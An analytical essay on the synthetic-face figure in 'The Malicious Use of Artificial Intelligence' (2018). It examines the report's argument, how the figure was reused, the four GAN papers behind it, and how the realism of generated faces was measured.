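# Synthetic faces from 2014 to 2017: the image-progress figure in "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence"

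## What does the figure show, and what did the report argue from it?

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, is a report on how criminals, governments and other attackers might use artificial intelligence (AI) to cause harm. It grew out of a February 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford. Its 26 authors worked at universities, OpenAI (then a non-profit AI research company), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital-rights group) and several other organisations. They sorted the threats into digital, physical and political security, and urged AI researchers to take possible misuse into account when choosing what to work on. Early in the report, in a short account of what AI could do at the time, they used a row of four computer-made portraits, Figure 2, to show how fast AI was improving. Other writers have since reprinted and extended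 the figure several times.

### The four portraits

The figure shows a row of four synthetic faces of people who do not exist, one for each year from 2014 to 2017. The 2014 face is small and grey. Max Roser, who reused it in Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), calls it a primitive image of a pixelated face. The 2015 and 2016 faces are in colour but still soft and misshapen. The 2017 face is a sharp, detailed portrait that looks at first glance like an ordinary photograph.

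According to the caption, the panels show "increasingly realistic synthetic faces" and come, in order, from papers by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, Radford and colleagues, Liu and Tuzel, and Karras and colleagues. All four papers use variations on the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the 2014 paper.

Goodfellow later posted links to the papers on Twitter, and Mathpix's *Generative Adversarial Networks*, an introduction to the technique, reproduces the post. The serial numbers in the links date the papers to June 2014, November 2015, June 2016 and October 2017. The gaps between them are 17, 7 and 16 months, so showing one face per year makes the papers look more evenly spaced than they were. The last paper appeared eight months after the Oxford workshop and four months before the report, so the authors added their most persuasive picture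 late in the writing.

### GANs, face swaps and deepfakes

A GAN consists of two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal settings. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator estimates how likely an image is to come from a set of real photographs. In each round of training, a program gives the discriminator a mixture of real photographs and generated images and corrects its wrong estimates. The program then adjusts the generator to make the discriminator more likely to rate its images as real. The generated images start out as noise and improve as the discriminator gets better at telling them from photographs. In a passage that Mathpix quotes, Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, in a contest that continues until the fake money passes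 for real. After training, researchers need only the generator, which can produce a new face from each new list of random numbers.

This is whole-face synthesis, which generates the face of a person who has never existed. In its basic form, the user cannot choose which face it produces. In a face swap, by contrast, software takes one real person's face, often a celebrity's, and fits it onto another real person's body in an existing photograph or film.

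The word "deepfake", which spread in late 2017, at first meant a face-swapped video. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), part of a yearly AI survey led by Stanford University, still defined it as superimposing one face on another. CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, applies it to realistic machine-made images and video in general. The wider usage makes it easy to mistake any progress in synthetic faces for progress in impersonation. A forger who wants to fake a president's speech needs that president's face. For a false social media account, an invented face may be better, since no real person can object to its use.

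### The argument

Brundage and colleagues begin by observing that researchers had made sudden gains at several of their most commonly studied tasks, and they illustrate two of these. In image recognition, they say, the best systems had improved in about five years from categorising around 70 percent of images correctly to 98 percent, past a human benchmark of 95 percent. They call image generation "even more striking". AI systems, they write, could now make images "nearly indistinguishable from photographs", where a few years earlier the results had been crude and obviously unrealistic. They also mention games, speech recognition, language comprehension and vehicle navigation, but do not illustrate them.

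"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" draws two conclusions from these gains. The first is that people could use synthetic images, text and audio to impersonate others online, or to sway public opinion by spreading generated content through social media. The second is that the gains are "early indicators of the potential of AI", because the techniques behind them are often general-purpose and had received significant attention for only about a decade. The report adds that it would not be surprising if AI systems soon became competent at a wider variety of tasks that matter for security.

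The report later explains why such competence would help attackers. A trained system can do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and anyone with more computing power can run more copies of it. New methods also spread quickly, because researchers publish openly and others often reproduce an algorithm within days or weeks. For forged media, this reasoning implies that more people could make forgeries and that each could make more.

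The worry about impersonation depends on the last panel, and on whether a picture of that quality deceives anyone. The forecast about AI in general depends instead on the change from the first panel to the last, and on whether portraits are a fair sample of the things people might ask AI to do.

Figure 1 is a graph from the Electronic Frontier Foundation's project to measure AI progress. It plots accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a dashed line for human performance. According to AI Index, the human figure comes from a test of just one person, who practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1 percent wrong. The editors call it "a very rough baseline".

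Still, a graph gives readers numbers they can check. Jack Clark of OpenAI, who co-wrote the report, gave much the same account to the US Congress two months after publication, but *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018) puts accuracy in 2012 at about 85 percent. That is hard to reconcile with a rise from 70 percent within half a decade, unless the count starts before 2012. The discrepancy is minor, since both versions end at 98 percent, above the human line.

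Nobody can check Figure 2 in this way. It has no scale and no human benchmark, and "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" does not explain how these four pictures were chosen from the many that each system could produce. It cites no experiment in which people tried to tell the 2017 faces from photographs, so the reader has to judge "nearly indistinguishable" from a single example. The claim is also about synthetic images in general, although the figure contains only faces.

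"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" qualifies the claim in two ways on the same page. It warns that significant near-term progress on any given task is not assured, and that many areas of research, including much of robotics, had changed far less over the decade. It also acknowledges that rapid progress on commonly studied tasks may mean less than it seems to, because researchers often choose those tasks for being "particularly tractable". A marginal note lists what makes a task promising for AI, including plentiful examples of success, quick signals of progress and little need for common sense.

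Portraits fit that description well, because photographs of faces are abundant and anyone can see at a glance whether a generated one has improved. The caution therefore seriously weakens the general conclusion, since fast progress on an unusually favourable task is a poor guide to progress on others. It weakens the worry about impersonation much less, because faces are the subject that matters most to an impersonator.

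### What the authors expected, and by when

The authors limited themselves to technologies that already existed, at least as research demonstrations, or that were "plausible in the next 5 years". That puts their horizon at early 2023. The University of Cambridge doubled the period in its press release, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, which warned of malicious use "in the coming decade". Several of the report's forecasts concern synthetic media:

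- In a list of scenarios for political security, attackers make highly realistic videos in which state leaders appear to make inflammatory comments that they never made.
- In a scenario about fraud, chatbots win a victim's trust through long conversations and "perhaps eventually" pose visually as another person in a video chat.
- People find it easier to deny true allegations, because anyone could have fabricated the evidence against them.
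- Forgery catches up with authentication. The authors judged that recording and authentication technology "still has an edge" in early 2018, but expected that high-quality forgeries might come to undermine the habit of believing what one sees on video.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" added that synthetic media might become a large portion of all media, and that there was no obvious reason why imitated voices could not become indistinguishable from genuine recordings.

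Brundage and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, which they say are not definitive forecasts and may in some cases not be technically possible within five years. They use the five-year limit to choose which technologies to discuss, not to predict particular events by 2023. This makes the forecasts hard to score, but readers can still check whether each kind of forgery became possible and whether people used it. Brundage and colleagues also note that propaganda does not need AI to be effective, which is a reason not to credit AI with every successful deception.

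These forecasts are mostly about video and audio of real, identifiable people, while the figure that introduces the subject shows still images of people who do not exist. The report comes closest to invented faces in its discussion of social media bots, automated accounts that pose as people with political views, but that discussion focuses on what the accounts write.

Deepfakes began to spread in late 2017, before the report was finished, when users of the discussion site Reddit started posting large numbers of face-swapped pornographic videos. The report describes this near the end of its chapter on security. The posters labelled the videos as fictitious, but the authors took the realism of some of them as an early sign that people might no longer be able to trust what they see. After heavy media coverage, Reddit and other sites, including pornography sites, began to remove the material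 and restrict discussion of the method. The authors thought this had probably slowed the spread of the tool at least somewhat, mainly among less sophisticated users.

The report's paragraph on face-swapping appears under countermeasures, as an example of what online platforms can do. The report calls the method "face-swapping algorithms" and does not connect it to GANs or to the four portraits. This case of actual misuse is some 35 pages away from the picture of technical progress, but readers are likely to connect the two.

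### How the row of faces travelled

In June 2018 the trade publication SecureWorld (2018) opened an article with a scenario in which aides hide a national leader's death behind a computer-made speech, and presented this as something the study considered possible within five years. SecureWorld reprinted the four faces, asked whether anyone would suspect that the 2017 image was not a photograph, and answered "Of course not." Paste's *10 Harrowing Examples from a New Report* listed image generation first. Its heading calls the images "indistinguishable from photos", and the word "nearly" appears only in the quotation below it. Neither article mentions the caution about tractable tasks.

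Researchers came to associate the row with Goodfellow. On 15 January 2019 Goodfellow posted a version on Twitter with the words "4.5 years of GAN progress on face generation" and links to five papers. The first four are those in the report, and the fifth, from December 2018, describes a system called StyleGAN. Two months later The Morning Paper's *Large scale GAN training for high fidelity natural image synthesis* (2019), a blog post about a different GAN paper, began with Goodfellow's row because it brought home "how fast things are improving". By August 2020 a survey of the field, *Generative Adversarial Networks for Image and Video Synthesis* (2020), credited Goodfellow with creating the image. The 2018 report had already printed the first four faces. It does not say who put the row together, but Goodfellow is thanked in its acknowledgements and may have been involved from the start.

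The AI Index reprinted the series in 2021 with faces for 2018 and 2020 added, crediting the individual papers and Goodfellow's post but not the 2018 report. It was also more careful about what the pictures could show, offering them as "qualitative examples" alongside the Fréchet Inception distance, a statistical score of how far generated images differ from real ones. It observed that by 2018 the faces had become so good that people could no longer easily judge further progress by eye, and that the field needed new methods of evaluation. A row of portraits therefore stops working as a measure of progress at about the point where deception becomes a serious concern.

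Roser's version for Our World in Data, published in December 2022, has nine images, one for each year from 2014 to 2022. The first four come from the same papers as the report's, and Roser describes the 2017 image much as the report does, as hard to differentiate from a photograph. A diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step, produced the 2020 image, and systems that make pictures from written descriptions produced those for 2021 and 2022. The subject also changes in the later images, and the last one shows a Pomeranian on a throne. The series fairly shows how much more image generators could do by 2022, but it no longer tracks improvement at one task.

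On 18 April 2018 Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, made the same argument in testimony submitted to a House subcommittee on information technology. Clark used the report's two examples, rising accuracy in image recognition and techniques "invented in 2014" that had brought fake images, audio and video close to photorealism. Clark argued that all of these advances relied on "the same essential machinery", much of it public, and so progress was if anything "set to accelerate".

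Clark then turned to deepfakes, cited the report, and asked what would happen if someone superimposed a politician's face instead of a celebrity's. Clark linked synthesis to face swaps through the point about shared machinery, which is a loose connection for so specific a threat. Clark also told the subcommittee that there was no indication that deepfakes had directly harmed anyone. That is hard to reconcile with Clark's own description of the videos, which put well-known people's faces on the bodies of pornographic actors.

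Clark testified again on 13 June 2019, at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on manipulated media. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), Clark forecast more bluntly that the problems of synthetic media "are going to get worse" and that convincing fakes will become easier to make. While preparing the testimony, Clark and colleagues found many free tools online for making deepfakes, some of which ran in a web browser. But Clark was less sure about the quality of the fakes than sixteen months earlier, when Clark and 25 co-authors had called such images nearly indistinguishable from photographs. Clark's short answer to the question of how good various systems were at generating synthetic media was now "we don't know!" Researchers had several algorithms for scoring generated images, but had not agreed on a standard and were unlikely to. Clark, who sat on the steering committee of the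 AI Index, asked the government to bring researchers and companies together to develop shared measures.

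## How did the four systems work, and what changed between the pictures?

All four systems train a generator against a discriminator. Almost everything else changed between 2014 and 2017, including the design of the networks, the photographs, the image size and the hardware. The researchers also had different aims, and only the 2017 paper was mainly about making large, realistic images.

### 2014: the original GAN

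Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, described training as a game over a single quantity, V. Here G(z) is the image that the generator makes from random numbers z, and D(x) is the discriminator's score for an image x, from 0 (certainly generated) to 1 (certainly real). The game is

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

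E is an average over real images in the first term and over random inputs in the second. V is highest when real images score near 1 and generated ones near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it.

Suppose the generator stays fixed for a moment. Write p_data(x) for the probability of an image among the real data and p_g(x) for its probability among the generator's images. The best possible discriminator then gives the image the score

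$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

An image three times as likely to come from the real data as from the generator should therefore score 0.75. If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, the best score for every image is ½, and V equals log ½ + log ½ = −log 4, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that no generator can do better than this against the best discriminator. Against that discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the real and generated distributions differ and is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise.

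The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Real training only approximates this. The researchers alternated one small update of the discriminator with one of the generator, and they acknowledged that the networks they used lack theoretical guarantees. They also warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which a generator trained too much between discriminator updates turns many different inputs into the same image.

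Training is also difficult at the start, when the generated images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with confidence. The discriminator's last step is a sigmoid function, which converts a raw number s into a probability. The gradient is the rate at which the generator's goal changes as s changes, and it governs how strongly training corrects the generator. If a fake scores 0.01, minimising log(1 − D), as in the formula, gives a gradient of size 0.01, while maximising log D gives one of size 1 − 0.01, or 0.99. Both goals push the score upwards, and the two gradients are equal at a score of 0.5, but at 0.01 the second is 99 times as large, when the generator most needs correcting. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended maximising log D, which leaves the end point of the game unchanged.

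They trained the system on handwritten digits, small colour photographs of objects and animals, and the Toronto Face Database. They do not give the size of their face images, but *A Generative Process for Sampling Contractive Auto-Encoders* (2012), which they cite, describes the database's faces as 48 × 48 pixels. *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks* (2014) gives the same size and counts 102,236 images, all in greyscale. The first panel is almost certainly 48 × 48 pixels, and it is grey because the training photographs were grey.

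Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that their samples were "at least competitive" with those of the better existing methods. On the face data, one older method did slightly better by their own numerical estimate. The row of portraits therefore begins with the first trial of a new technique, which may not have produced the best synthetic faces possible in 2014.

### 2015: a design that trained reliably

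Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, called the 2014 images "noisy and incomprehensible". They mainly wanted to know whether a GAN could learn image features useful for other tasks, such as classification. For that they needed GANs that trained reliably at higher resolution, but earlier attempts to build them from convolutional networks had failed.

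A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image and applies the same weights at every position. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output values, so it has to learn the same pattern afresh for each part of the picture. After what they describe as "extensive model exploration", Radford and colleagues settled on a family of designs called DCGAN, with these rules:

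- Use strided convolutions to change the size of the image. Many networks of the time shrank images by pooling, a fixed rule such as keeping the largest value in each small block. A strided convolution moves its filter more than one pixel at a time, so it shrinks the image while training determines what to keep. The generator uses the reverse operation to enlarge the image.
- Use batch normalisation in both networks. This rescales the inputs to each unit so that they have a mean of zero and a variance of one across a batch of training images, here 128. It proved critical in getting deep generators to start learning, and it prevented them from collapsing all their samples to a single point. Applying it to every layer made training unstable, so the authors left it out of the generator's output layer and the discriminator's input layer.
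- Remove fully connected hidden layers.
- In the generator, set negative values to zero after each layer except the last, which uses a function that keeps pixel values between −1 and 1.
- In the discriminator, shrink negative values to a fifth of their size instead of discarding them.

Radford and colleagues also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a fifth of the usual value. They found these rules by trial and error, and none of them follows from the 2014 theory. They reported that some instability remained in long training runs.

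For faces, they collected the names of people born in the modern era from DBpedia, a public database, and searched the web for pictures of them. This gave 3 million images of 10,000 people. They ran a standard face detector over the images and kept about 350,000 face crops with high enough resolution. They thank NVIDIA for donating one Titan X graphics processor but do not say how long they trained the model.

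The second panel's size is less certain than the first's. Radford and colleagues say their bedroom-scene generator, which enlarges a small grid in four steps, outputs images of 64 × 64 pixels. They give no size for faces, but they describe no separate design for them either, so 64 × 64 is the most likely size.

They also found a way to adjust the generated faces. They averaged the random inputs that produced a few faces looking left, did the same for a few looking right, and took the difference between the two averages as a "turn" direction. Moving other random inputs along this direction reliably turned the faces. A user still could not ask for a particular person, but could change some properties of an invented one.

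### 2016: matched pairs of faces

The third panel comes from *Coupled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Liu and Tuzel, 2016), which had a different goal. Liu and Tuzel wanted to generate matching pairs of images, such as the same face with and without glasses, without training on any matching pairs. Such pairs are hard to collect. A pair showing the same person with and without blond hair, they point out, would require the person to dye their hair.

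Their system, CoGAN, trains two GANs together. One discriminator receives real faces with the attribute, and the other receives real faces without it. The generators receive the same random numbers and share their early layers, which determine the general content of a picture. Their last layers, which fill in the detail, are separate. In the face network, the generators share five of their seven layers. The discriminators share their later layers, although tests on handwritten digits showed that this had little effect on how well the paired images matched.

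The two generators produce matching faces because they share layers. The formula doesn't directly reward a match, since each generator only has to produce images that its own discriminator rates as real. But the shared layers determine most of a face, so the most efficient solution is for both generators to produce the same face, with differences introduced in the last layers. When Liu and Tuzel removed the sharing in their digit experiments, the two GANs produced unrelated images. They add that the method would fail for kinds of image with no high-level content in common.

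The CoGAN researchers used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs labeled by attribute, and trained a separate CoGAN for each of three attributes. The split for smiling was nearly even, with 97,669 smiling faces and 104,930 others, but only 13,193 faces had glasses and 189,406 did not. The researchers resized the photographs to 132 × 132 pixels and trained on random 128 × 128 crops.

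The third panel has about four times as many pixels as the second, if the second is 64 × 64. But the paper's new idea, sharing layers, has little to do with that increase. The networks are similar to DCGAN but deeper, with the same reversed strided convolutions, batch normalisation and learning rate. Liu and Tuzel did not try to show that their faces were more realistic than earlier ones, or claim that they were the best anyone could generate in 2016. They considered the popular scores for generated images flawed, and measured only how well pairs of digits matched.

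### 2017: growing the networks

*Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) addressed the difficulty of generating large images with a GAN. The fine detail in large images makes fakes easier to detect, and the generator then gets less useful guidance from the discriminator. Large images also fill a graphics processor's memory, so each training batch can contain only a few.

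Their system, usually called Progressive GAN, starts with images of 4 × 4 pixels, enough for a rough arrangement of light and dark. After training the discriminator on 600,000 real images, the program adds layers to both networks and doubles the resolution to 8 × 8. It repeats this until the images reach 1024 × 1024, after eight doublings in all. The old layers keep training throughout. The networks learn where the eyes and mouth go before they have to produce skin texture and strands of hair.

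New layers start with random weights and would disrupt the trained ones if they took effect at once, so the program fades them in over another 600,000 images. During the fade, the output blends the new layers' image with an enlarged copy of the old layers' image, and the new image's share rises steadily from 0 to 100 percent. The program blends two resolutions of the real photographs in the same way, then trains for 600,000 more images before the next doubling.

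Karras and colleagues added three other techniques:

- Minibatch standard deviation makes the generator's images more varied. The program measures how much each feature differs across the images in a batch, averages the results into one number, and gives that number to the discriminator as an extra input. A generator that made the same face every time would produce a value of zero, which would give it away.
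- Equalised learning rate keeps all the weights learning at the same speed. The usual training methods take steps of similar size for every weight, so weights that span a wide range take longer to adjust. Karras and colleagues start all weights from the same distribution and rescale them by a constant for each layer whenever the network uses them.
- Pixel normalisation stops the signals in the two networks from growing out of control as they compete. After each convolution in the generator, the program divides the feature values at each pixel by their root mean square, which brings them to a standard overall size.

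The 2017 system did not use batch normalisation, which Radford and colleagues had found critical. Its 1024 × 1024 stage used batches of only three images, too few for reliable averages. It also replaced the 2014 formula with a loss based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The main thing it still shared with the 2014 system was the contest between two networks.

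### The making of CelebA-HQ

No existing collection of photographs was good enough for this, so Karras and colleagues built their own, CelebA-HQ, from the 202,599 photographs in CelebA. Most public datasets in GAN research had resolutions between 32 × 32 and 480 × 480. The CelebA originals ranged from 43 × 55 pixels to 6732 × 8984, and some showed crowds or only part of a face.

The researchers passed each photograph through a neural network that removes compression artefacts, then another that enlarges an image four times and fills in plausible detail. Where a face ran up to the edge of the picture, they extended the background by mirroring and blurring it. They used the positions of the eyes and mouth to rotate and crop each picture to a consistent framing, then resampled it to 1024 × 1024 pixels. They ranked the results by a measure that penalises blur and kept the best 30,000, about one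 in seven.

Some of the fine detail in the photographs used to train the fourth panel's system was therefore synthetic. The enlarging network had added it, and that network had been trained adversarially, as a GAN is.

In the October 2017 version of the paper, Karras and colleagues report training on a single NVIDIA Tesla P100 processor for 20 days, until they saw no further improvement. In a revised version, they report using eight of the newer Tesla V100 processors for four days.

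### Methods, data, computing power and selection

| Panel | Resolution | Colour | Training data | Choice of samples in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues | 48 × 48, from descriptions of the dataset | Grey | Toronto Face Database, about 102,000 images | "Fair random draws, not cherry-picked" |
| 2015, Radford and colleagues | Probably 64 × 64; stated only for bedrooms | Colour | About 350,000 face crops from the web | Not stated |
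| 2016, Liu and Tuzel | 128 × 128 | Colour | CelebA, 202,599 images | Faces on paths between random inputs |
| 2017, Karras and colleagues | 1024 × 1024 | Colour | CelebA-HQ, 30,000 images | Main images "selected" |

The change from grey to colour reflects only the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues generated colour pictures in the same 2014 paper, using a dataset of objects and animals. With a colour face dataset, the first portrait in the row would also have been in colour.

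Higher resolution accounts for much of the visual effect. The pixel count rises 64-fold between the third panel and the fourth, and about 455-fold over the whole row. Better methods clearly contributed to the last jump too. Karras and colleagues compare their results with those of an earlier megapixel GAN, trained on other data, whose images are the same size but have much less detail and variety. Progressive growing also saved computing time. In a speed test at full resolution, the growing networks processed 6.4 million images in 96 hours, and the team estimated that ordinary training would have taken about 520 hours. They also had to create a dataset of faces at this resolution, because none existed.

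Brundage and colleagues suggest in a marginal note that larger datasets help to explain recent gains in AI, along with computing power, better algorithms, shared software and investment. But the last and best of these four faces comes from the smallest dataset. The quality of the photographs improved instead, and there is direct evidence that this matters. When Karras and colleagues trained on the original CelebA at 128 × 128, some of the generated faces were blurred or jagged, which they attributed to flaws in the photographs that the model had faithfully reproduced.

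Those 128 × 128 experiments are also the best evidence for the methods. The authors kept the data and resolution fixed, added their techniques one at a time to a strong GAN from earlier in 2017, and ended with clearly better images and scores. The techniques therefore helped, but the experiments do not measure the gap between the third and fourth panels, because they did not start from CoGAN. None of the four papers reports an experiment that would separate the effect of the methods from that of the data, such as training DCGAN on CelebA-HQ or Progressive GAN on the Toronto faces.

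The effect of computing power is even harder to isolate. Goodfellow's group used GeForce GTX 580 graphics cards, Radford's had at least one Titan X, and Liu and Tuzel do not report their hardware. Only the 2017 paper gives a training time. Failed runs also use computing power, but papers seldom record them. *Are GANs Created Equal?*, a large comparison by Lucic, Kurach and colleagues at Google, found that most GAN variants could reach similar scores given enough tuning and enough restarts from different random weights. It concluded that apparent improvements may come more from the computing budget than from fundamental changes in the algorithm. This is a reason for caution, especially about the earlier steps in the row, where nobody held the budget fixed.

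Selection probably exaggerates the contrast between the first and last panels. The 2014 paper shows random draws, whereas Karras and colleagues call their main 1024 × 1024 faces "selected". They describe the bedrooms and other scenes in their appendix as "non-curated", but do not say this of the extra faces there. Picking one face from each paper for the row was a further round of selection. The size of the effect is unknown, but anyone can check it by drawing random faces from the trained networks that Karras and colleagues released.

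## How realistic were the faces, and how realistic are they now?

The four papers have no measure of realism in common, so Brundage and colleagues could not have used a graph instead of the row of faces. Researchers introduced two automatic scores in 2017, but these compare collections of images and cannot show whether a particular face would fool anyone. Finding that out requires human judges, and in 2019 a team at Stanford University had people judge faces from the 2017 system. Other researchers have since tested its successors.

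### Four papers, no common measure

Goodfellow and colleagues tested their generator by estimating how probable real images were under it. A GAN produces images but cannot give the probability of any particular one, so they used a Parzen window estimate. They generated a set of images, centered a small bell-shaped probability distribution on each, and calculated how probable a set of real test images was under all the distributions combined, with higher scores being better. On faces, the GAN scored 2057 ± 26 and a rival method, the stacked contractive auto-encoder, scored 2110 ± 50. These ranges overlap, so the rival's lead may be due to chance. On handwritten digits, the GAN scored highest, with 225 against 214 for the next best method.

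In the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues warn that the estimate has somewhat high variance and performs badly in high-dimensional spaces. Images are high-dimensional, since every pixel value is a dimension. They used the estimate because they knew of nothing better.

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed that the estimate can rank crude imitations above real images, which makes it useless as a guide to realism. Real handwritten digits, treated as if a model had generated them, scored 243. A simple model built with k-means, a standard method for sorting data into groups, scored higher, at 313.

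An exact likelihood would not have helped either. Suppose a program outputs a good model's images 1 percent of the time and random noise otherwise. It gives every image at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model does, so its log-likelihood is lower by at most log 100, or about 4.61. The log-likelihoods of two models of 32 × 32 images can differ by thousands, so a program that almost always outputs noise can score higher than one that makes much better images.

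Radford and colleagues cited this work when they declined to report likelihoods for DCGAN. Liu and Tuzel also avoided the popular measures, and instead scored CoGAN's paired digits by how many pixels agreed. One kind of pair scored 0.952 out of 1, but this score doesn't measure how realistic CoGAN's faces were.

### Two new scores

The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) comes from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They passed the real photographs and 50,000 generated images through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, and recorded the values in one of its last layers. These values describe the content of a picture better than raw pixels do. For the generated images they computed the mean m of these values and the covariance C, which captures how much the values vary and how they vary together. They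 did the same for the real images, marked here with w. The score is

$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

Tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If the network produced only one value per image, with standard deviation s across images, the formula would reduce to (m − m_w)² + (s − s_w)². The first term grows when generated faces differ from photographs on average, and the second grows when they vary less or more than photographs do. When Heusel and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise, blur and black rectangles to celebrity photographs, FID rose steadily.

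Karras and colleagues used a different score for Progressive GAN, the sliced Wasserstein distance (SWD), which compares small patches:

- Take 16,384 images and split each into levels of detail, from a 16 × 16 version with only the broad layout up to the finest texture.
- Cut 128 patches of 7 × 7 pixels from each level of each image, about 2.1 million patches per level. With three colours, each patch is a list of 147 numbers.
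- Do the same with the real photographs. Project both sets of patches onto a line in a random direction, sort them along it, and average the gaps between patches of equal rank.
- Repeat for 512 directions and average the results.

A low distance at the coarsest level means the large structures resemble those in the photographs, and at the finest level it means the edges and noise do. Even at the coarsest level, a patch spans less than half the width of the image, so SWD cannot directly measure whether the two sides of a face match.

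The first three papers predate FID, but researchers later used it to score some of the systems. Heusel and colleagues trained DCGAN on CelebA and got 21.4, or 12.5 with their new training rule, which gives the two networks separate learning rates. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, scored Progressive GAN at 7.79 on CelebA-HQ. The newer system's score is lower, and therefore better, as expected, but the scores are based on different sets of photographs and should not be plotted on one curve.

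Scores for the same system on the same collection can differ just as much. Karras and colleagues built on WGAN-GP, a GAN from earlier in 2017. For that system on CelebA, Heusel and colleagues report an FID of 3, Lucic and colleagues report 30.0, and Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *HYPE*, report 43.6. The groups did not all use the same network design, tuning or number of test images. A graph of FIDs collected from different papers would show these differences along with the progress.

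### How much did better methods help?

Karras and colleagues used SWD to score each successive change in their 128 × 128 experiments on CelebA. They stopped every run except the last after the discriminator had seen 10 million real images.

| Configuration | Average SWD (× 10³) |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 9.28 |
| With progressive growing | 4.28 |
| With batches of 16 images instead of 64 | 46.23 |
| With revised training settings | 8.07 |
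| With minibatch standard deviation | 7.04 |
| With equalised learning rate | 4.39 |
| With pixel normalisation | 3.56 |
| Larger network, longer training | 2.96 |

Progressive growing more than halved the distance, and all the changes together brought it only a little lower, to 3.56. Large images require small batches, and when the team cut the batch size, the distance jumped to 46.23 and the faces looked unnatural. The later changes corrected this, which made 1024 × 1024 faces possible.

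An older score, MS-SSIM, barely changed between the first row and the last (0.2854 to 0.2828), although the faces had plainly improved. MS-SSIM compares generated images only with one another, so it measures how varied they are, not how closely they resemble photographs.

Lucic and colleagues suspected that tuning and computing power explained much of the apparent progress in GANs. They compared seven GANs that differed mainly in their training formulas, giving them nearly the same network design and trying 100 combinations of settings for each on each of four datasets. They then retrained the best version of each 50 times. No formula did best on all four datasets. On digits, the 2014 formula that maximises log D had an average FID of 6.8 and WGAN-GP had 20.3. On CelebA the order reversed, with 55.0 for the 2014 formula and 30.0 for WGAN-GP.

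The doubts raised by Lucic and colleagues do not refute the result for Progressive GAN. In their own study, the gap on faces between the old formula and WGAN-GP was much larger than the variation between retrainings. They did not test Progressive GAN, and they held the network design fixed, while progressive growing changes the network during training. They also acknowledged that differences between methods might be larger at higher resolutions. Their warning about tuning applies to the table above, where revised settings, including the removal of two kinds of normalisation, lowered the score from 46.23 to 8.07.

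In December 2018, Karras, Laine and Aila introduced StyleGAN, which converts the random input into a second list of numbers and uses it to adjust every layer of the generator. Fresh noise at each layer supplies details such as the placement of hairs. They also collected Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a set of 70,000 photographs at 1024 × 1024 with a wider range of ages, ethnicities, accessories and backgrounds than CelebA-HQ. On FFHQ, Progressive GAN had an FID of 8.04 and the full StyleGAN had 4.40. But the old design reached 5.25 with longer training, better settings, a smoother way of resizing images and a different training formula, so about three-quarters of the improvement came from these changes rather than from the new generator design.

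### Could people tell?

Zhou and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to sort real faces from generated ones. To qualify, a worker had to classify at least 65 percent of each kind correctly in a trial. Thirty workers then judged each system. Each worker saw 100 images, knew that half were real, had unlimited time and earned a two-cent bonus for every correct answer. The researchers chose the generated faces at random rather than picking the best ones. An overall error rate of 50 percent means people did no better than guessing.

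| System | Training photographs and size | Fakes judged real | Photographs judged fake | Overall error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | CelebA, 64 × 64 | 1.7% | 5.9% | 3.8% | 43.6 |
| BEGAN | CelebA, 64 × 64 | 6.2% | 13.8% | 10.0% | 67.7 |
| Progressive GAN | CelebA, 64 × 64 | 46.2% | 34.4% | 40.3% | 2.5 |
| StyleGAN, truncated | CelebA, 64 × 64 | 62.2% | 39.3% | 50.7% | 131.7 |
| StyleGAN, truncated | FFHQ, 1024 × 1024 | 28.4% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 13.8 |
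| StyleGAN, not truncated | FFHQ, 1024 × 1024 | 18.5% | 19.5% | 19.0% | 4.4 |

"Truncated" means that the researchers kept the generator's inputs close to the average, which makes the faces less varied and usually more realistic.

Progressive GAN did far better than the two older systems. Paid judges who were looking for fakes mistook nearly half of its 64 × 64 pixel faces for real ones. At that size, roughly that of a small profile picture, "nearly indistinguishable" is at most a slight exaggeration. But the 2017 portrait in the figure has 256 times as many pixels.

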